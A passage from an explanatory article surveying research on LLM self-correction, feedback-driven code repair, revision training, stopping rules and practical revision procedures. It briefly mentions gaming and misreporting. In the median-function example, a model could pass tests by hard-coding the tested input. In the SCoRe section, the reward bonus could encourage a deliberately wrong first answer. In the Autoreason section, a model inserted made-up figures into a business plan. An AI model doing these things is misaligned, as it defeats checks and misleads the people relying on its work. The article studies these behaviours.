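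Answer format also matters, though the evidence conflicts. In Stav and colleagues' tests, all five models improved significantly on the open BBEH questions, but only two did on the multiple-choice ones. The two sets contained different questions, so format may not explain the difference. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* by asking the same questions in both formats. They tested six models, most of them small, for up to five rounds on questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions.

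On open-ended questions, the models made most of their gains in the first round or two. After that, accuracy levelled off or fell, as revisions drifted from the question and replaced right answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose slowly, and most answers stayed the same whether they were right or wrong. A fixed list of options seems to make both corrections and new errors rarer, but not in every case, since GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple choice. Huang, Chen and colleagues attributed that loss to wrong options that looked relevant enough for the model to switch to them when prompted to reconsider its first choice.

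In open answers, some apparent repairs may also be nothing more than a corrected format that the grading program can now read.

If a task has no single right answer, a model may replace its draft for no good reason. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to steer a partner toward certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at least slightly, so the game alone doesn't explain the drop.

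Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then asked them to check their wrong solutions. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29.1%. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix.

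The idea makes sense, since the errors a strong model still makes are the ones its own reasoning failed to prevent, but the evidence for it is limited. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true repair rate could be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both other models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku labeled only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong.

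The newer results are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest of the five models Stav and colleagues tested on SAT, and it corrected all of its few errors there. On open BBEH questions, it corrected only 9% of its errors, the smallest share of the five. Its accuracy still rose because it changed only about one in 200 of its right answers to wrong ones.

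## What outside feedback and training change

When a model critiques its own draft, it can draw only on the question, the draft and what it learned in training. If a gap in that learning caused a mistake, the same gap can keep the model from finding the mistake. Outside feedback is information the model didn't produce itself, such as a test result, a tool's output or a correct label, so it can supply what was missing from both the draft and the model's training.

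Telling the model what went wrong can raise the repair rate. A reliable check can also protect right answers, because the software running the loop never asks the model to revise an answer that passes. The answer key served as this check in the GSM8K experiments.

### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

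```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle item, which is right for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, the median is the average of the two middle items, but this function returns the higher one.

The user's software runs two tests. The list [7, 1, 5] gives 5, as it should. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] should give 2.5 but gives 3. The software then sends the model the original request, the program and the details of the failure. The model now has a specific input, the expected output and the actual output, which together point to lists of even length. It might reply with this:

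```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[middle]
    return (ordered[middle - 1] + ordered[middle]) / 2
```

Both tests pass, so the loop ends. A model asked only to "check your code" might have found the same error, but it might also have approved the program or changed something that worked.

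The value of the feedback depends on how the software reports the failure. A plain Python assertion shows which check failed but not that the function returned 3. The tests also cover only some inputs. Both versions crash on an empty list, and neither test reveals this. A model could also pass the tests by adding a special case for [1, 2, 3, 4].

### How much test results help

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran this kind of loop with seven models at temperature 0. If a program failed, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error message, and had up to four attempts to fix the program. The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

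| Model | Solved at first | Solved after repairs | Share of failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 93.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 96.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 90.2% | 63.6% |

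On MBPP, a set of 257 basic programming problems, the gains were larger, ranging from 16 to 30 percentage points. On HumanEval, the smallest model repaired the smallest share of its failures. The differences among the other models are imprecise because each had only 20 to 44 failures.

Across all seven models, 229 HumanEval programs failed at first. The first repair attempt fixed 34% of them. Even with outside feedback, each later attempt fixed a smaller share of the programs still failing (14%, then 12%, then 4%), which left 110 unsolved. The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, where the error message nearly identifies the fault, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives a wrong result.

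A test can help even if the model never sees the result, because it can be used to pick a working program from several independent attempts. Arimbur compared this approach with repair for four models. Llama 3.3 70B solved 90.9% of the problems with five fresh attempts at temperature 0.8, and 93.3% with repairs. Scout solved 86.0% with fresh attempts and 89.6% with repairs, Qwen3 32B tied, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts. Much of the gain from repair may therefore come from having a test to identify a working program, and less from the content of the error message. Repair did use fewer tokens, less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The comparison also varied the temperature, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the message.

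The gains are probably somewhat overstated. The same tests were used for feedback and for grading the final program, so a program that fit only those tests would pass. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first failures also seem to have come from trouble extracting the code from its replies rather than from errors in the code's logic.

### Why good feedback may not be enough

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models feedback that should have been close to ideal. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error, with access to the right answer, all earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full solution. Software masked the final answer in the explanation, and the model tried again, for up to ten rounds. The five models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks covered mathematics, science and general knowledge.

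Detailed feedback helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on problems from the 2024 AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only "The answer is wrong!" But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback successfully. Even the best models stayed 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

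The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never got right on four of the tasks. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, it labeled 62.8–100% of them as failures to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others as cases of poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

Jiang and colleagues call the main category "feedback resistance", but a model might also understand a hint and still be unable to carry it out. That seems likely on an artificial task that applied hexadecimal rules to ordinary multiplication, where no model exceeded 20%. "Resistance" fits better on multiple-choice questions, where the models could have found the answer by elimination but often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already rejected.

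Drawing 25 new answers and discarding those already rejected raised accuracy, but not to the target. The cause of the remaining failures is still unknown. They had no clear link to the model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and different models failed on different questions.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tested 19 models using a program that checked every draft and listed all the remaining violations, so poor feedback can't explain the failures. The tasks involved writing text with an exact word count, with given words in given positions, or with a set number of sentences plus a further restriction such as forbidden words. Each model attempted 480 cases of each kind, with up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both averaged success rates of at least 99%, but weaker models failed more often despite the exact feedback. Size didn't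 explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%.

Better first drafts didn't explain the differences in the models' success. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same Qwen3 14B drafts toward an exact word count, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Some models barely responded to the numbers in the feedback. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero across requests that ranged from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

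Of the runs that failed to produce an exact word count, 84.8% repeated an earlier draft character for character, and 55.4% ended with three identical drafts in a row. So a model can keep returning the same text even when the prompt lists what is wrong with it. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of escaping the repetition on the next step by 42 percentage points, but final success rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. In other combinations of model and task, deleting this material made escape less likely.

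Small models may also be unable to turn a correct answer into useful advice. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic questions. After a wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that wasn't allowed to reveal the answer. It then retried the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Many hints were too general, illogical or meaningless, and the longer a model's hints were on a dataset, the less its accuracy tended to improve.

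The researchers argue that a model that fails when shown the correct answer would also fail without it. That is reasonable for finding the error, but the model also had to write a hint and then solve the problem from the hint alone, apparently without its earlier draft. A low score could reflect difficulty with either step. The token limits were also low for the reasoning models in the test, at 2,048 or less.

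### Training a model to revise

One response to these failures is to train models to revise. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and then revise its answers. One method, STaR, trained the model on revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another, Pair-SFT, trained it on wrong answers paired with separately generated right ones.

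The repair and damage rates below come from the paper's counts, which it gives as shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples of right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
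| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

STaR's training examples all started from a wrong answer, so they never showed the model when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right overcorrected this, and the model trained with Pair-SFT stopped changing wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. The second is behavior collapse, in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then hardly change it. This scores as well on the training problems as real correction does, so training does not favor correction.

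Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. This deals with the first cause, since the model always practises on its current mistakes. To prevent collapse, the first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalizes the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus,

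b = α(s₂ − s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns an extra 2 points, and turning a right one into a wrong one costs 2. Otherwise the bonus is zero.

A bonus like this could encourage a model to give a wrong first answer on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, because first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Both parts of the method contributed. The second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

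On MATH, SCoRe mainly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. On programming problems, it more clearly helped the model fix wrong answers, and a second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. The researchers trained only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether a third attempt would help.

### Revision inside the reasoning

Reasoning models learn to revise before they answer because their training rewards only a correct final answer. A model can write a step, find a problem, go back and try something else. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from models trained this way and in 3–15% of responses from comparison models. The gap appeared in all seven model families tested.

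A later request to improve the answer can therefore fix only the errors that survived this process, and it has more right answers to damage. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports that Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 1,220 of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. A second pass repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) and damaged 31 of the 1,220 right ones (2.5%), so accuracy fell slightly despite the higher repair rate.

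On Corr2Cause, a harder test of causal reasoning, the same model corrected 213 wrong answers and made 49 correct answers wrong, a gain of 7.3 points. An extra pass can also help a model that reached its token limit before it finished reasoning. In the grade-school test, about half of Phi's first reasoning texts reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, so those results may not apply to a model that can reason for as long as it needs.

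### Finding the faulty step

Rewriting a whole solution to fix one wrong step can introduce errors into the correct steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning one step at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model had to identify the first faulty step. Software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

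The experiments covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of questions. When an answer key identified the wrong answers, the method produced what the researchers call a "self-correction lift" of 15–31%. It worked better than asking a model to quote the faulty passage from the same reasoning when it wasn't divided into steps. With separate steps, the reasoning before the cut was sound in 36–90% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 17–67% without them. Continuing from sound reasoning led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as continuing from text that still contained an error. A panel of Claude models labeled the first error, so these figures are approximate.

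Without the answer key, the model had to judge whether an answer needed correction. Over repeated rounds it flagged more of the wrong answers but recognized fewer of the right ones. Part of this decline is probably a selection effect. An answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it, so the right answers that remain are the ones it finds hard to recognize, and it may still change them to wrong ones.

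Overall, the procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. At those rates, it would help only a model whose initial accuracy is below about 73%. For all models with at least 14 billion parameters, a version that passed the model's explanation of the error to the next attempt matched or beat two methods that rewrite the whole answer.

### Revision loops in mathematical proof

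Revision loops suit proofs because one gap can invalidate pages of otherwise sound work. Proofs also show how far a system can get without outside feedback if it trains and repeats its checks.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) found that when their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model with a reward that weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. A fatally flawed proof could still earn the model up to 0.24 if it described the flaws accurately, but nothing if it called the proof perfect.

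The trained model then benefited from extra passes. On hard olympiad problems, it often recognized that a proof was invalid but reached its 128,000-token limit before it could fix everything. Allowing up to eight attempts in sequence substantially raised the average quality of the final proofs, as judged by the team's own verifier.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger loop that NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three versions of one model wrote 384 proofs per problem, and two of them each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. Otherwise it sent up to 16 of the best proofs back for revision with the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required.

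Of the four contest problems it solved completely, three needed no revision and the fourth needed one round. Revision mattered more on a separate set of 30 problems, where one version of the model working alone had accepted proofs for 7 problems after the first round and 23 after the eighth. Each round also added 128 new attempts, so some of that gain could come from the extra attempts. But in a related test, doubling the fresh attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with accepted proofs only from 13 to 14, which suggests that the criticisms helped.

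The judges were deliberately strict, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a rejected right proof stays in the pool and can still be selected. In an ordinary revision request, by contrast, the new version replaces the old one. In a check of 300 proofs, the panel accepted 1.1% of those that a separate jury of models considered wrong and rejected 81.3% of those the jury considered right. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a similarly strict safeguard, in which a solution has to pass five checks in a row.

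Repeated judgments can't catch an error that all the judges miss. At the end of the contest, the system's own judges and the separate jury both put its score at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave it. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both groups of judges gave the proofs more than the one point each that the official graders did. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot.

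A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a formal proof mechanically, and *OProver* (2026) reviews systems that use the assistant's detailed error messages to revise failed proofs. This is much like repairing code with tests, except that a passing proof covers every case of the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

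## How to word a revision request, when to stop and which version to keep

Most people who ask a model to revise something have no proof assistant or answer key to guide it. They can still choose how to word the request, how many passes to run and which version to keep.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known recipe for a revision loop. It uses one model and three prompts. The first asks for a draft, the second asks for feedback on the draft, and the third asks for a rewrite that uses the feedback. The feedback and rewrite steps repeat until the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, up to a limit of four times. The rewrite prompt includes every earlier draft and its feedback, so this is an append loop.

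The prompts included worked examples to show the model how to give useful feedback, which had to identify the passage to change and suggest a specific change. For instance, useful feedback on a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time would be that this is slow and that the program could use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead.

The experiments used GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all long outdated. These are the scores for GPT-4:

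| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence that includes 20–30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Scores rose by about 20 points on average across all tasks and models, but that average mixes different measures. The two dialogue scores, for example, add up to 100 because they are shares of votes in a direct comparison, so the "gain" of 49 points means that evaluators preferred the refined reply about three times out of four.

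In mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, so it rarely pointed to anything to correct. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases from code optimization and mathematics in which the loop failed to improve the draft. In its feedback, the model suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of these cases and misidentified the location of the error in 33%. It got the rewrite wrong after good feedback in only 6%. This suggests that a user can help most by telling the model what is wrong, or at least what to look for.

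### Say what "better" means

Madaan and colleagues tested whether specific feedback matters by replacing it with a generic remark, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or removing it. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On code optimization the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, perhaps because "faster" is already a fairly clear goal.

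Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague and targeted requests over 12 turns. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, each worked on 50 scientific ideas, 50 data-science programs and 50 hard mathematics problems. After the first turn, a model saw only its latest output and the request, not the original task. The vague requests were "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". The targeted ones asked for more novel or more practical ideas, faster or more readable code, and mathematics with more detail or a different method.

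The targeted requests mostly improved the intended quality. When asked for practicality, Claude produced ideas with near-perfect feasibility scores by turn 8. When asked for readability, GPT-OSS-20B raised its code's readability score from 8.64 to 9.10 out of 10. But other qualities could get worse. When Claude was asked for speed, its pragmatism score, which measures whether a program is suitably simple for its problem, fell from 9.34 to 2.44. A request should therefore also specify what must stay the same.

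Vague requests made Claude's programs grow more than 40-fold, and almost none of them still worked. The stronger models' pass rates often fell close to zero by turn 4. The experiment's design probably caused part of this collapse, because a model that isn't given the task lacks information about what the tests require. This is a good reason to include the original task with every revision request.

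In mathematics, asking for more detail on each step gave by far the best results. Llama's accuracy reached about 82% with that request, compared with 34% for "improve it", 44% for "make it better" and at most 16% for "refine it". The 82% is hard to believe, though, because the problems were of olympiad difficulty, Llama's overall accuracy started at 6.9%, and Claude reached only 76%. A Gemini model graded the solutions and may have scored long, detailed ones too highly.

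The exact wording of the vague requests is also unclear. The paper's main text gives it as "This code can be better. Improve it." The appendix, which lists the exact prompts, has "This code is good, improve it." Only the first implies a defect, and the bug-report experiments described earlier suggest that this difference can matter a lot.

Two informal experiments used vague requests. In Max Woolf's "write better code" experiment, described earlier, "better" could have meant faster, simpler or more thorough. In *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, Johnson (2025), a technical writer, asked Gemini to improve a blog post over ten rounds. Johnson thought the second and third drafts were the best. Rounds 7 to 10 mostly swapped words, and Johnson found the final version so awkward and pretentious that the original seemed the better one to return to. This is one writer's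 opinion of one post, but it fits the other evidence.

The wording can also determine whether a text settles. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrote its own prompt. All runs in the study's "freedom" mode settled, but none of the three runs in "happiness" mode did. In the "happiness" runs, the prompt grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 by the twentieth version, because GPT-5.1 kept adding statements that it was allowed to have positive internal states.

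Here are some weak requests beside better ones. The better ones are examples based on this evidence, but no study has tested their exact wording.

| Weak request | Better request |
| --- | --- |
| "Make this better." | "Make this paragraph clear to a reader who is new to the subject, in at most 120 words. Keep every name, number and claim. If it already does this, reply 'No change needed'." |
| "Improve this code." | "Make this function faster for lists of a million numbers. Keep its name, inputs and outputs. If you can't identify a slow step, reply 'No change needed'." |
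| "Are you sure?" | "Check each step of this solution against the problem. Change the answer only if you can name the step that is wrong. Otherwise reply 'No change needed'." |

A better request names the criterion, specifies what must not change and allows the model to leave the draft alone. Even with that permission, models in the coding experiments described earlier broke correct programs and sometimes made fewer of the necessary edits. Software that runs a revision loop has to recognize the reply "No change needed" and keep the old draft. Otherwise, it will send that reply back to the model as the next draft to improve.

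Some instructions belong in the first request. A large gain from revision may simply mean that the first prompt left something out. Huang, Chen and colleagues showed that a fuller initial prompt eliminated Self-Refine's gain on the constrained writing task. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes code and repairs it after failed tests. The first repair raised the number of solved tasks almost tenfold when the first prompt left out the tests, but by less than 5% when the prompt included them.

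### When the edits stay small

Wu and colleagues propose their test for an approximately settled text (two passes in a row below 0.02 in edit distance and 3% in word count) as a stopping rule. Their fitted curve for abstracts, 0.0585 · exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070, gives these average distances:

| Pass | t | Edit distance | Below 0.02? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.066 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0.030 | No |
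| 3 | 2 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 0.011 | Yes, so stop |

If the word count is also steady, the loop stops after the fourth pass. The last two passes mostly confirm that the text has settled.

The threshold has to be higher than the curve's floor of 0.0070. A threshold of 0.01 would stop the loop after the sixth pass, but at 0.005 the loop would never stop for a text that followed the curve. The same threshold also allows larger changes in longer texts. In a 1,500-character abstract, 0.02 is 30 characters, or about five words. In a 60,000-character report it is 1,200 characters, enough to rewrite a paragraph, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to each section separately.

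The word-count condition is useful because a text can keep growing while most of its wording stays the same. In "happiness" mode, the vocabulary overlap between GPT-5.1's successive prompts stayed high and steady, but the prompts grew by an average of roughly 4–11% per pass.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) measures how much a draft's meaning changes each round, instead of how many characters change. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the loop stops when the embedding barely changes for two rounds in a row. Requiring two rounds makes sense because the changes got smaller at every step in only about 5% of runs.

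In Shrivastava's test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages, and a second copy of the model criticized each draft. The stopping rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, and the quality score hardly changed (−0.004). But keeping the first draft used 86% fewer tokens than six rounds and scored slightly higher (+0.030, which could be chance). The revisions had no measurable benefit on average, so the rule mainly reduced the number of tokens used on them.

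Both rules detect only whether the text has stopped changing. The user still has to check whether it is good, because a model will copy an error it doesn't detect just as it copies a correct statement.

### When the text goes in circles

Comparing each draft only with the one before it will miss a cycle, such as Qwen's swapping of "begin" and "start". Saving every version and comparing each new one with all the earlier ones will catch it. In Qwen's case, the third version matches the first exactly, so the cycle can be detected after two passes.

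At temperature 0, if the model sees only its latest draft, one exact repeat is enough reason to stop. Above temperature 0, one repeat is a warning, and several are a good reason to stop. Long texts rarely repeat exactly, so checking for an earlier version within a small edit distance works better.

When a loop starts to cycle, another pass with the same request is unlikely to help. The user can pick the best version in the cycle, add new information or start from a fresh draft. Which version the user picks matters, because some cycles in the bug-fixing experiment alternated between a working program and a broken one.

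### How many repair attempts to allow

When a program keeps failing its tests, the user has to decide how long to continue.

Most of the benefit usually comes early. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts to repair failing programs, and 53% of the total gain in tests passed came from the first attempt. About 38% of the runs that never recovered returned the same wrong program all ten times, and about 49% did so when the prompt included the full history. Including the history didn't raise the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on the hardest set of problems by 7.5 percentage points.

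A failing program was also 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Much of this difference must reflect how hard the task was, but it still suggests that repair works mainly on tasks that a few fresh attempts might have solved anyway.

Many tools allow three repairs, and Kiecker and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They ran five kinds of repair loop with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, but the loops differed a lot. OpenCodeInterpreter hardly improved after the first repair when its prompt included the tests. A plain chat loop that wrote tests for Java programs kept improving for longer, with gains of 11.5% on the third repair, 12.7% on the fourth and 5.9% on the fifth. Its average gains, compounded, suggest that stopping after three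 repairs would have missed about a fifth of the tasks it solved within ten. Kiecker and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The effect of repeated revision also depends on the model. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily with each repair, while models without built-in reasoning levelled off early. Repeated repair fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but often failed to fix faulty logic.

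In *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (Zheng, Xue et al., 2026), models translated app screens for Huawei's operating system, then repaired their code using the compiler's error messages. The gains took five rounds to level off. For Qwen3.6-27B, repair alone raised the share of Android screens that compiled from 0% to 20%. The share stayed low partly because Qwen rewrote the whole file each time and kept reintroducing structural errors it had already fixed. It reached 70% with a system that also gave Qwen a ready-made code skeleton, a worked example and a screenshot. When repairs stall, giving the model better information may help more than asking for more attempts.

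A fixed limit of three is therefore a reasonable default, but it is better to continue while the number of passing tests is rising and to stop early if the model returns the same program.

### Why the last version may not be the best

Self-Refine and most simple loops return the last draft. This makes sense only if each pass tends to improve the text. If passes can also make it worse, a good draft from the middle of a run may be lost. Madaan and colleagues saw this with acronyms, where one quality could improve while another declined. They had the model score several qualities and use the scores to select a balanced version.

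Shrivastava estimated that taking the highest-scoring round for each question, instead of always taking the sixth, would have raised the quality score by 0.115. On average, the best round was between the second and third. The true benefit is probably smaller, because Shrivastava used the same noisy scores to pick the best rounds and to measure their quality. Even if all six drafts were equally good, noise would make the highest-scoring one look better than the rest.

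SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT (2026), in *Autoreason*, describe a loop that can keep the old draft. Each pass has four steps:

1. A critic lists problems in the current draft without suggesting fixes.
2. An author revises the draft to address them.
3. A synthesizer combines the strongest parts of the draft and the revision.
4. Three judges rank the unchanged draft, the revision and the synthesis without knowing which is which.

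A first-place ranking earns three points, a second-place ranking two and a third-place ranking one. The version with the most points becomes the new draft, and the old draft wins ties. The loop stops when the old draft wins twice in a row. Each role runs in a new conversation, so no judge sees the history or the criticism.

They compared this with four simpler methods on five business-writing tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. Seven LLM judges ranked the results. The scores come from these rankings, so they are comparable only within a column. The highest possible score is 35.

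| Method | After one pass | After repeated passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoreason | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| Write a critique, then revise | 28.4 | 22.4 |
| Criticize harshly and rewrite | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Make minimal improvements | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| "Improve this document" | 17.8 | 12.2 |

The simpler methods ran for 15 passes, and autoreason ran until it stopped. After one pass, the judges preferred the harsher rewrites and put the minimal edits last. After repeated passes, autoreason came first and the plain request to improve the document fell to last.

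Running longer could make the text worse. In one run, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT continued past the stopping point at pass 15, and six of seven judges preferred the version from pass 15 to the one from pass 25. On the same task, they also ran the critique method for 90 passes to match autoreason's number of model calls. The result scored 11 out of 21. The critique method's version from pass 15 scored 16, slightly more than autoreason's 15, with far fewer model calls. In the main comparison on this task, however, autoreason had scored a perfect 35 and the critique method 13, so the rankings are not very stable.

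With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, autoreason won every vote on three tasks, while all four simpler methods scored worse on average than the unrevised first draft. But Sonnet 4 was the judge both inside the loop and in the final comparison, so autoreason had been selecting for what the final judges would favor. When Haiku did the judging inside the loop, autoreason's average lead over the first draft shrank to 2.4 points (20.7 against 18.3 out of 28).

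Stronger models didn't always benefit from autoreason. With Sonnet 4.6 on an open-ended design task, it ran for 50 passes without stopping and came last, because the judges nearly always preferred a new synthesis. On a startup pitch with eight fixed facts and a 500-word limit, it came first, though its text exceeded the limit by 132 words. A clear limit on content may matter as much as the judges.

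The method also needs many model calls, about six per pass and 60–150 per task. No people rated the writing, and models can favor text like their own. The judges also couldn't check the facts, and one business plan gained precise figures and customer details that the model had made up. On 150 programming problems, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT tested a related method that replaced the three-way vote with a written analysis of why the program failed. Sonnet 4.6 solved 77% with this method and 73% with the best of six separate attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

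You can compare each revision with the current version by hand and replace the current version only if the revision is clearly better.

### A short procedure

For prose:

1. Put the purpose, the audience, the length limit and all the necessary facts in the first request.
2. For each pass, start a new conversation with the original task, the current draft and one targeted request.
3. Compare the two versions without looking at which is newer, or ask someone else to. Check that the names, numbers and claims haven't changed.
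4. Keep the old version unless the new one meets the stated purpose better. Stop when the old version wins twice, the edits stay small for two passes or an earlier version returns.

For code with tests:

1. Include the requirements and most of the tests in the first request, and hold a few tests back.
2. If the program passes, don't ask for a repair.
3. If it fails, send the task, the program, the input that failed, and the expected and actual results. Save every version with its test results.
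4. Allow about three repairs, and more if the number of passing tests is still rising. If the same program comes back, start afresh or add information.
5. Keep the version that passes the most tests, then run the held-back tests on it.

For questions with one right answer:

1. If there is a reliable way to check the answer, such as substituting it into an equation, use it and ask for a revision only if the check fails.
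2. Otherwise, ask the original question several times in new conversations and take the most common answer.
3. Before using a revision request routinely, try it on similar questions with known answers, and count both the repairs and the damage. A request to verify first may do less harm than "Are you sure?"
4. If a revision changes the answer, treat the disagreement as a reason to check another source, because the second answer isn't necessarily the right one.

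## What long chains of edits do to documents and code

People who work on a document for weeks usually make a series of different requests rather than repeating one. They might ask a model to convert a ledger to euros, then split it by category, then add new entries. Each request should leave most of the content unchanged. But if the model writes out the whole file every time, it has to copy that content and can make mistakes.

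### How small losses add up

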